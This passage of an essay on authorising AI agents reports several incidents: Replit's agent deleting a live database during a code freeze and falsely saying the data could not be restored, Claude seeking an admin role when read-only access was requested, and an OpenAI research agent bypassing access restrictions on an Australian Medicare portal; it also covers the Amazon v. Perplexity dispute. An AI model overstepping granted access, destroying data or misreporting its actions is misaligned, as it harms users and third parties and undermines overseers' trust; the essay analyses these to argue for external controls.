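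Lemkin had the authority to forbid the change, but he gave his order in the same conversation as all his other requests, and the agent could still delete the live database. If Replit had removed the agent's access to the database during the freeze, or required Lemkin to confirm the deletion outside the conversation, a misinterpretation alone could not have caused the deletion.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, its reply confirmed the deletion but incorrectly stated that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back. An agent's account of its own mistake is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to do next. Users need a log and a way to restore data that do not depend on the agent.

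Lemkin made the incident public, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days and offered a refund. He announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Replit had the change authority that Lemkin lacked, because only it could make those changes for every customer.

An agent can also try to obtain more access than its user intended. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the assignment.

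### Amazon and Perplexity: who may admit an agent

Lemkin and Replit agreed that the agent should obey Lemkin, but Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disagree about whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to access Amazon's online store.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. It can also log into the user's account and place orders.

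Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity on 31 October, accusing it of breaking an earlier agreement to keep its agents out of Amazon's store. Amazon said it had first noticed Comet's agent there in August. The agent did not identify itself as one, which would have allowed Amazon to block it. In practice, the dispute centres on this identification. A shop must be able to recognise agents to set rules for them, but it can then also refuse any it dislikes, including those of its competitors, and Amazon sells AI agents too.

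Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the company from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An appeals court put the order on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

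In August the appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. Because the Assistant is a tool and not a person, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity break in.

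Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions at each step, so Perplexity does much more than the maker of an ordinary browser. The court accepted that Perplexity might send instructions but held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. It left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant enough to change that conclusion.

The ruling does not decide whether Perplexity must pay if the Assistant causes harm, such as by ordering the wrong goods. It also leaves Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service for customers. A customer could therefore use an agent with the court's approval and still break Amazon's rules. If Amazon enforced those rules by closing accounts, customers would bear the consequences of its dispute with Perplexity.

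Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). Perplexity argues that internet users have a right "to choose whatever AI they want" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Both principles are reasonable up to a point. People have long sent assistants to shop for them, but a shopkeeper can usually see who has come in and ask them to leave.

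The court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September. Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of that complaint but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

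Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a lawsuit alleging that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page a user visited, even when the user had switched off access to their browsing history. If that is true, the setting, like Lemkin's freeze, was not enforced.

### The Medicare portal: a party that had granted nothing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After it failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution, it bypassed the restrictions on the Medicare statistics portal.

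The files contained general statistics and internal program files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian government also believes no personal data were involved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew what from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

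| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and test runs. |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check. |
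| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness. |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public. |

OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to report it. Nobody at the agency read the email for a day and a half, and senior officials didn't hear about the incident until several days after that. Services Australia's staff investigated and worked to secure the portal, and OpenAI offered them a briefing and evidence. Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

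An approval prompt would not have solved the basic problem, because a researcher at OpenAI could have stopped the agent but had no right to approve its entry into an Australian government system. The rule for asking does not help much here either. If L includes only the user's own losses, the agent can ignore harm to others. Even if L includes everyone's losses, the affected agency is not there to give or refuse approval. When a website refuses access, the agent should stop, and its developer needs to enforce that limit outside the model.

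Responsibility was also hard to assign. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The police said they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not determined whether one had taken place.

OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this let OpenAI notify New South Wales of another unauthorised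 access within 48 hours.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. It plans a regulator that can test models and penalise companies, a duty to report incidents by a deadline, and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to search their records for incidents others have not noticed. The government had not yet set the deadline.
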